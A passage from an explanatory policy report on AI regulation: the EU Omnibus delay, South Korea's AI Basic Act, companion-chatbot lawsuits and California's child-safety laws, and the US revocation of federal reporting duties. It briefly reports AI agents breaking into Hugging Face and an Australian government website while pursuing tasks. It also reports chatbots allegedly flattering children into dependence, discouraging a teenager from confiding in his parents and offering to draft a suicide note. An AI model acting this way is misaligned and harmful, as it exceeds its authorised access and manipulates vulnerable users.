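Supporters of the Omnibus deny that it weakened the AI Act. Michael McNamara, who helped steer it through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the Omnibus extended timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". The high-risk duties had not yet begun, so the delay removed no existing requirement. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant and might have spent money on the wrong safeguards.

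These are good reasons for a delay, but the delay still loosens the rules. The EU postponed companies' legal deadline of August 2, 2026, by 16 months. During that time, a job applicant rejected by a biased program has less protection than the act had promised.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Suppose the company with the recruitment software launched it in October 2026. The software would have had to comply from its first day under the original dates, but the company can now keep selling the same version to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Many companies redesign software often, so some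 will lose this exemption quickly, but the delay gives others a reason to launch early and change little.

Some of the less noticed changes are permanent. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, only to take measures to support such understanding, with no particular level required. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people. It moves machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into a separate machinery law by August 2028. The change to staff training loosens the rules. The machinery change may also loosen them, depending on the requirements the Commission writes.

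The loosening may well affect more companies than the tightening. Only a small group of developers train models with systemic risk, while the high-risk rules will apply to employers, banks, schools and police forces across the EU. The two sets of rules also address different harms, so a single net measure of the change would be misleading. The EU kept its schedule for rules on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but postponed rules on everyday harms such as unfair hiring.

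The new dates are fixed in law, but the old ones were too, and the EU still postponed them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time but doesn't specify what happens if it fails. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to defend as a technical adjustment, because the EU would by then have had three years to prepare since adopting the act.

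## What does South Korea require, and have other countries done the same?

Since January 22, 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to put safeguards around AI that affects important decisions, and to manage the dangers of the most powerful systems. The fines are small, and the government is delaying most of them for at least a year. Most of the comparable countries below have not passed a similar binding law.

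### From passage to entry into force

The National Assembly passed the act, which merged 19 bills, on December 26, 2024, according to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026). Both sides of the assembly supported it overwhelmingly, even though the assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol earlier that month for declaring martial law. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* counts it as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's.

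The act promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. In the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), its purpose clause combines protecting human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". The government wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and that goal guides its plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The plan cites recent American and Chinese AI plans as background.

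Companies' duties under the act began on schedule, even though a government with that ambition had a reason to postpone it. The government could have done so when the assembly amended the act on December 30, 2025, three weeks before it was due to begin. The changes mainly helped the industry, for example by encouraging public bodies to use AI, and the last of them took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

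Officials called South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but this is true only among countries. The EU's duties for the most capable models and California's SB 53 were already in force.

### Notices, labels and high-impact AI

The act covers companies that develop AI and companies that use someone else's AI in their own products or services, including foreign companies with users in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily users in Korea. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports.

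The broadest duties are about transparency. A company must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI or on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It must also label generated content, and give clear notice when an image, video or recording is hard to tell from a real one. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes guidance that is more flexible about content that stays inside a service. A game can use a logo or a pop-up, but a video that users can download and share needs a clearer label.

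High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of ten areas listed in the act. These include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government could have added more areas in the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the act's details, but chose not to. IAPP takes this as a sign that the government was reluctant to expand oversight.

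A company has to check whether its system is high-impact before offering it. Under the ministry's guideline, the answer depends on the area of use, how serious and frequent the harm could be, and how far people actually control the result. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer, gives an example in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column published by 정 (2026). A program that corrects spelling in job applications only assists the recruiter, but one that ranks applicants in effect decides who is rejected. A human signature on the form is unlikely to change that if the recruiter simply copies the ranking.

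A company with a high-impact system needs a plan for managing risk and another for protecting users, and it must let people supervise the system. It must be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, and it must document all these measures. The act is less strict about fundamental rights. Companies need only make efforts to assess a system's effect on those rights, according to the law firm Cooley. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, but the answer may take a long time.

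### The most powerful systems

Article 32 of the act covers what the decree calls high-performance AI, roughly the same category as frontier models. A company must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such AI throughout its life cycle. The company must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the minister on what it has done.

The decree limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions at once, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*:

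- Training took at least 10^26 operations in total.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Korea took the American threshold into account in setting its own. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Korea's second and third conditions, so a model could exceed both thresholds and still be exempt from the Korean duties if its developer shows that the likely harm is narrow. Korea has no revenue test, so a company with a very large model but little revenue would avoid most of SB 53 but could have to meet every duty under Article 32.

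In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard, although the government expected some to do so later. This was already doubtful for computing power, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish this figure, so the ministry could have reached a different answer if it relied on official numbers. By 2026 several American developers had passed California's threshold, which is the same, so whether the South Korean standard covers their models now depends more on its other two conditions.

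The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and that both sets of duties then apply. A hospital's diagnostic tool built on a very large model might be an example.

In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a binding notice on how to comply with Article 32. Under the proposal, a company would report to the ministry three times after a safety incident. The first report would be due within 24 hours of the company learning of the incident. Within seven days of that first report it would describe its immediate response, and within 15 days it would explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat. The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than SB 53's usual 15 days.

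It may also cover more incidents. The draft covers cases in which an AI failure, or something similar, actually harms someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. Korea's constitution protects property and privacy as fundamental rights, so a theft of confidential data might qualify even if nobody was injured. It is less clear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because models that break into another company while pursuing a task have not obviously failed in the ordinary sense.

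The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA objected that companies would have to prepare for rules that an official working group, set up in March, might soon change. It also wanted a longer first deadline and a definition of incidents limited to death, serious injury or major property damage. BSA filed this request to delay and narrow the rules three days after OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although a trade group does not speak for each member on every point.

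BSA's better argument is about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and if the other conditions hold, the second company must meet all the duties in Article 32. It would have to assess risks from the original training, which it never saw, while the first developer would have no duties under that article. The problem is real but probably uncommon, since most companies that adapt a model use a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

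### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won a year. California can seek nearly 50 times as much for one violation of SB 53.

The fine also applies directly to only some of the duties. According to Cooley, a company risks it by not telling users about AI, by not appointing a required representative, or by defying a corrective order or an inspection. A developer that neglects its risk assessments under Article 32 would therefore be fined only if it then ignored an order from the ministry. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A large developer has much more to fear from that power than from the fine, since each day offline in Korea could cost it more than $21,000.

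The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, which will last until late January 2027 or later. During this period, it will generally not open fact-finding investigations or impose fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has not postponed its power to suspend a service, but without an investigation it would often struggle to justify a suspension. In practice, it can therefore use its powers mainly after serious harm has occurred.

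Lee stresses that companies must still meet their duties during the grace period, which defers only the penalties. A company that skipped its high-impact review in 2026 has broken the law, and may find this hard to hide later because it will have no record of the review. The act counts as a tightening because it is new, binding and in force, and carries penalties, although enforcement has barely begun.

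### Too vague or too weak

Start-ups complained that the act was too vague. When it took effect, the Startup Alliance, which supports young Korean companies, warned that these companies might choose the most cautious option because they could not tell what the law required. Start-ups are less able than large companies to pay lawyers to interpret a guideline on high-impact AI, so they may drop a feature instead.

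Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other civil society groups argued that the act was too weak and did little for the people AI affects. The act mostly protects "users", and when a hospital or bank buys an AI system, the user can be the institution rather than the patient or borrower.

These two complaints partly overlap, because vague wording can also leave people unprotected. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave an example at a seminar in Seoul in November, according to 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Suppose a bank builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The act applies to companies that "provide" AI, and the bank could say that it provides only loans and uses the AI internally. On that reading, it would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who don't know this can hardly challenge the result. Kang did not say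 this reading was correct, but said the law should rule it out.

Ten months after the act took effect, a specialist in the field feared that it might not cover AI used only inside a company, while business groups feared that it did. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large businesses, asked for 19 changes to the act and objected that internal AI faces the same rules as services for customers, as 박 (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*.

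The list of high-impact areas is also unclear. It gives hiring and loan decisions as examples of judgments about a person's rights and obligations. Lee thinks the wording could extend to promotions and insurance. Kang thinks it is unsettled whether setting insurance premiums, automated investing or other personnel decisions count. Some companies are considering treating such systems as a separate "medium-risk" group, which would give customers some protection even if the act turns out not to apply.

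Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the same seminar that the act also lacks enough detail on compensation and on how developers and operators should share responsibility. AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because they can take many steps in a short time and leave investigators unsure which step went wrong. But Jeong wants lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of new rules before adding them.

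Members of Korea's assembly introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026, some stricter and some more lenient than the current law, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance, and a third would add work assignments and personnel management to the high-impact list. A more lenient bill would drop the labeling duty for simple edits such as color correction. All nine were still pending in early August, so none had yet tightened or loosened the rules.

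The ministry was also rewriting its guideline on high-impact AI by September. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for responsible development rather than a slower pace, in an article whose headline said Korea could not afford to slow down (서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026)). In November the presidential AI committee decided that the government should generally amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defense and security, which the act does not cover (김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026)). Korea has therefore kept the act despite its competitive ambitions, but the details could still become stricter or looser.

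### What other countries did

Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, describes Korea's act as part of an international turn toward regulating AI by risk. The EU and Korea fit that description, but a list of only the places that passed laws would leave out any counterexamples. To check the claim against countries that weren't chosen for their results, the table includes Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada, the only G7 members outside the United States and the EU. It also includes Australia and Vietnam. The table covers laws on AI in general or on frontier models, but not narrower measures on deepfakes or children's use of chatbots.

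| Country | What it did, 2024–2026 | Tightened? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Passed an AI promotion act in May 2025 with no penalties and no specific safety duties for developers | No |
| United Kingdom | Said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models; deferred the bill | No |
| Canada | Let its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapse in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended | No |
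| Australia | Proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, dropped them in 2025, announced a frontier AI law in November 2026 | Not yet |
| Vietnam | Passed an AI law in December 2025 with duties for high-risk systems; in force since March 2026 | Yes |

Of the five countries, only Vietnam tightened its rules, which makes two of six with South Korea included. Vietnam is also the least neutral choice in the table, because it passed a law when many countries had not. Without it, the count is zero of four. China, which already had binding rules on generative AI, added a duty to label AI-generated content in September 2025.

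However, none of the five repealed an AI safety duty that already bound companies. The Canadian and British bills never became law, and Australia's first plan was only a proposal. These countries had few rules to relax, so they are poor evidence that rivalry makes every government relax its rules. They fit better with the claim that rivalry keeps governments from adopting rules they would otherwise have chosen. Japan's government said it wanted the country to be the most AI-friendly in the world, and in its act it mainly asks companies to cooperate with official policy.

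Canada's AI bill lapsed because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament while his party chose a new leader, which had nothing to do with AI. But the next government did not simply bring the bill back. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economy. Competition may explain that decision better than it explains the bill's lapse.

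Australia changed course again after OpenAI told the government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government judged that the company had not disclosed enough. Two months later, the government announced a plan to require any frontier developer that wants to do business in Australia to accept independent evaluations and report incidents. A new regulator would oversee the developers. The government has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will begin, and it has already withdrawn one earlier set of mandatory rules before they reached Parliament.

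## What has been done about companion chatbots and children?

Companion chatbots are AI systems for ongoing, human-like personal conversation. California has passed two laws to protect children who use them, and the second requires outside audits and lets injured children sue. Most other action since 2024 has come through lawsuits and investigations, which can punish one company without creating new duties for the others.

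### The alleged harms and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026), he had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued, and other families brought similar cases. The company settled several in 2026, so no jury decided whether its product had caused a death.

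The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to them for help and offered to draft a suicide note. In October 2026 the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of the private cases in California's courts now form a single coordinated proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families still don't know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Causation will be hard to prove, because a suicide rarely has a single cause.

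State attorneys general have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports another suit, filed by Texas on October 23.

The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that its models flatter users and imitate emotion to make them dependent. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). All of these cases were at an early stage in December.

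Meta's large settlement with the states in August 2026 concerned social media, so only its legal approach is a precedent for the chatbot cases.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). He did not say how much each contributed, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that regulation caused the company to fail.

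Character.AI then put its users' conversations up for sale. Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened on November 20. (Dupré counts 42.) The attorneys general say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had any right to the data it used to build its models.

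On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the platform at auction, including its app and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Dupré identifies the firm's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment company. Disney won a license to some of the intellectual property for $20 million.

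### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners approved the orders 3-0.

They used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, as the FTC (2025) noted in its announcement. The companies must answer, but they don't have to change their products. The FTC asked them how they:

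- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release
- tell users and parents about risks
- enforce their own age limits
- use or share what people tell the chatbots

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its inquiry by early December 2026. This is not unusual, since its similar study of social media companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. The inquiry could still lead to a lawsuit or a rule, but so far it has not tightened any rules. The FTC's investigation of safety incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is separate.

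In the FTC's announcement of the inquiry, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was important to consider the effects on children and also to keep the United States a "global leader" in the industry. The FTC went ahead with the inquiry despite his concern for American leadership, though a request for information places little burden on a developer.

### Regulators abroad

Italy's data protection authority acted first. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, an American companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no working age check. In 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. The fine enforced existing duties under the EU's general privacy law.

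In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used legal notices to ask four companion chatbot services, including Character.AI, how they protected children. Since March 2026, separate industry codes, which the regulator can enforce, have required such services to keep sexual and self-harm content from children.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. They would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship, and would require a person to take over a conversation when a user threatened suicide. The proposals were stricter than the rules most American states had at the time, although American officials often cite China as the reason not to burden AI companies.

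### California's first law

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service, and video game characters that discuss only the game, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

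This definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* lists ChatGPT among the affected products.

Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it has three more duties:

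- disclose that the user is talking to AI
- remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content

Operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the law lets injured people sue.

Child safety advocates preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared this would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

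### Adam's Law

A year later the legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate approved the final version 39-0 on August 31, 2026, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The law, which followed his veto of an earlier chatbot bill, was much stricter than the chatbot law he had already signed. His veto of SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, had instead led to a milder law.

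The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), first requires an operator to account for users' ages, either by using the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store provides under another California law or by giving every user the protections meant for children.

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

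The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot can't send a child push notifications or draw on earlier conversations, though the memory rule is somewhat more flexible for those aged 16 and 17. A child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. These defaults stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating in a child. The same duty covers behavior that might make a child dependent, such as:

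- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to be conscious or human
- using excessive flattery
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or confiding in an adult
- telling the child to hide their use from a parent

If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot something that leads the operator to conclude there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide, the operator must refer the child to a crisis service. It must also either connect the child directly to a crisis line or notify a parent whose account is linked, unless notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. If it notifies a parent, or knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. A family that later sued would then have evidence that the company might otherwise have deleted.

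### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

An independent auditor must check an operator's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's release if that is later, and every two years afterward. An operator also needs an audit before a major update that it has assessed as riskier for children. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

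Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Character.AI, whose platform sold for just over $32 million, would almost certainly have been exempt. A revenue threshold makes sense for frontier models, which are expensive to train, but a small company can build a companion chatbot on someone else's model and reach millions of teenagers.

The rules on auditors may also have a gap. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the shorter one applies because AB 1405, the law on registering AI auditors, also passed, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms. The shorter version omits the detailed standards for auditors' competence and independence. AB 1405 doesn't require registration until January 1, 2029, so a company that completes its first audit in 2028 could apparently use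 an unregistered auditor.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 200 children could cost $1 million, which is the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A negligent violation affecting 20,000 children could cost $100 million.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages. They can sue over violations of the duties on crisis response, default settings and the chatbot's behavior, including prohibited advertising during a chat, but not over the risk assessments, the audits or the ban on selling children's data. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. SB 53 does not give victims of a catastrophe a similar right to sue.

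Children will have less protection for six months between the old law and the new one. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so they should lapse on January 1, 2027, when California laws ordinarily take effect. Their replacements don't begin until July. In between, California won't require break reminders for children, though the suicide protocol will still apply to all users and companies have little reason to remove features they have already built.

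### Other states and Congress

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, before California's. Operators must have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 on mental health chatbots. The chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their operators generally may not sell the health information users share with them.

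Legislators elsewhere had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Companies could face criminal fines of up to $100,000 if their chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide. The bill does not appear to have become law. The Trump administration's plans to override state AI laws make an exception for child safety, which gives states more room to regulate children's use of chatbots than to regulate frontier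 models.

The main measures differ in their legal force:

| Measure | Kind | New binding safety duty? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders to seven companies | Inquiry | No | No known findings |
| Australian notices to four services | Inquiry | No | Issued October 2025 |
| State suits against OpenAI | Lawsuits | Not unless a court orders one | Pending |
| Character.AI and several families | Private settlements | No | Settled in 2026 |
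| Italian fine on Replika's developer | Enforcement of privacy law | No | €5 million, 2025 |
| Australian industry codes | Enforceable codes | Yes | In force since March 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Statute | Yes | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Statute | Yes | In force; duties toward known minors end in January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Statute | Yes | Signed; most duties begin July 2027 |
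| GUARD Act | Federal bill | No | Not law |

### Free speech

Technology companies have argued that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to accept this argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The case settled before an appeals court could rule on it. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have also rejected attempts to use Section 230 as a defense. That federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post, so it fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies.

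SB 1119's risk assessments could be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of an earlier California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions and censor content for the state. California can reply that SB 1119 focuses more on how a product behaves, such as whether it flatters children or discourages breaks, and that the assessments stay private. That reply seems stronger for time limits and notifications than for rules on what a chatbot may say.

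### Age checks and lost benefits

Ambrose objects that many chatbot bills copy age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media laws, where she thinks they failed. An adult who has to upload an identity document before asking about a medical problem gives up some privacy, and a leak could expose both the document and the conversation.

SB 1119 reduces this risk by using the age bracket from the device, so the chatbot company does not need to see an identity document. This method is less accurate, because the bracket generally depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device. The GUARD Act would be harder to evade but more intrusive. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from minors, which most chatbot conversations do not contain.

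Restrictions may also deprive some children of useful support. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill, acknowledges that companion chatbots can offer support and comfort. A teenager with nobody else to talk to might lose that after two hours. The law does let chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but it leaves most limits to parents, which helps a child less when the parents are the problem.

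The law also gives companies a reason to exclude children, because operators that do so avoid the audits and most other duties. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025, before any of these duties applied. Exclusion may be safer for some children, but others will pretend to be adults and get none of the protections.

Lawmakers heard opposite complaints about AB 2023, a companion bill to SB 1119. The American Innovators Network said the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said it did not go far enough (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2023*). The audit exemption for smaller companies favors the start-ups.

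Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), ARI calls for a legal duty of care instead of voluntary commitments. Character.AI's history supports ARI's position, since the company made its largest change after families sued. A voluntary promise to protect users' data also offers little protection once a bankrupt company has to sell its assets.

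### Is this AI safety?

These laws are AI safety rules in the broad sense, but they regulate different things from the frontier laws. SB 53 addresses catastrophes involving very large models, while SB 1119 applies to products of any size and to an injury to a single child.

The two fields still overlap. OpenAI, Google and Meta have duties under both kinds of law, which rely on risk assessments and published policies. Some of the failures may also have a common cause. A model that learns to please its users can tell a programmer that broken code works, or agree with a teenager that life is hopeless. The lawsuits have also begun to combine the subjects. The eight states cite the attack on Hugging Face alongside the harm to children, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

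The chatbot laws, however, are weaker evidence than the frontier laws that safety rules can tighten despite geopolitical competition. A two-hour limit on a teenager's conversations may reduce a company's revenue, but it doesn't slow the training of the company's next model, so a government could believe everything Sacks wrote about China and still sign SB 1119.

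## Which safety duties has the US federal government dropped, and what replaced them?

The federal government has dropped one important safety duty, which required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department on the training, security and testing of their largest models. President Biden created the duty by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Since June 2026 the Trump administration has asked developers for early access to their models, incident reports and outside audits, but nearly all of this is voluntary.

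### The reports on large models

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, and the state laws later used the same figure. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23.

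Each company had to tell the department:

- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected the training from sabotage and theft
- who held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

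The order's advantage was that the government could learn about a dangerous model while the developer was still training it. However, it did not let officials block a release because of what they read in a report, and unlike SB 53, it did not require a company to follow a safety plan.

### Duties and drafts

Only part of this had taken effect by January 2025. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to require the leading developers to report, including on their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to disclose every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

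| Measure | Had it bound companies? | What happened | Loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models and clusters | Yes, from early 2024 | Trump revoked the order behind them | Yes |
| Permanent rule on quarterly reports | No, only proposed | Not finalized before the revocation | No |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | No, only proposed | Not finalized before the revocation | No |
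| Pre-release testing by the AI Safety Institute | No, voluntary | Continued under a new name | No |

The revocation clearly loosened federal safety rules, though it affected only a few companies. It removed the president's instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could revive the duty as long as Congress kept the act in force.

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 to replace Biden's order. It set a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered that policy. In April, the White House budget office rewrote the rules for the government's own use of AI. The new rules still require agencies to do testing and impact assessments for the uses with the most serious consequences, but they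 don't bind developers.

Geopolitical rivalry does not fully explain the revocation of Biden's order, although the new order is written in those terms. Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's order, and the 2024 Republican platform accused it of imposing left-wing ideas and hindering innovation. DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington on the day of the revocation, so when Sacks cited DeepSeek against Biden's order, he was defending a decision Trump had already made. China had not relaxed its own rules on generative AI, so the US was not copying a Chinese rollback.

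### The AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute could never compel a company to do anything. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

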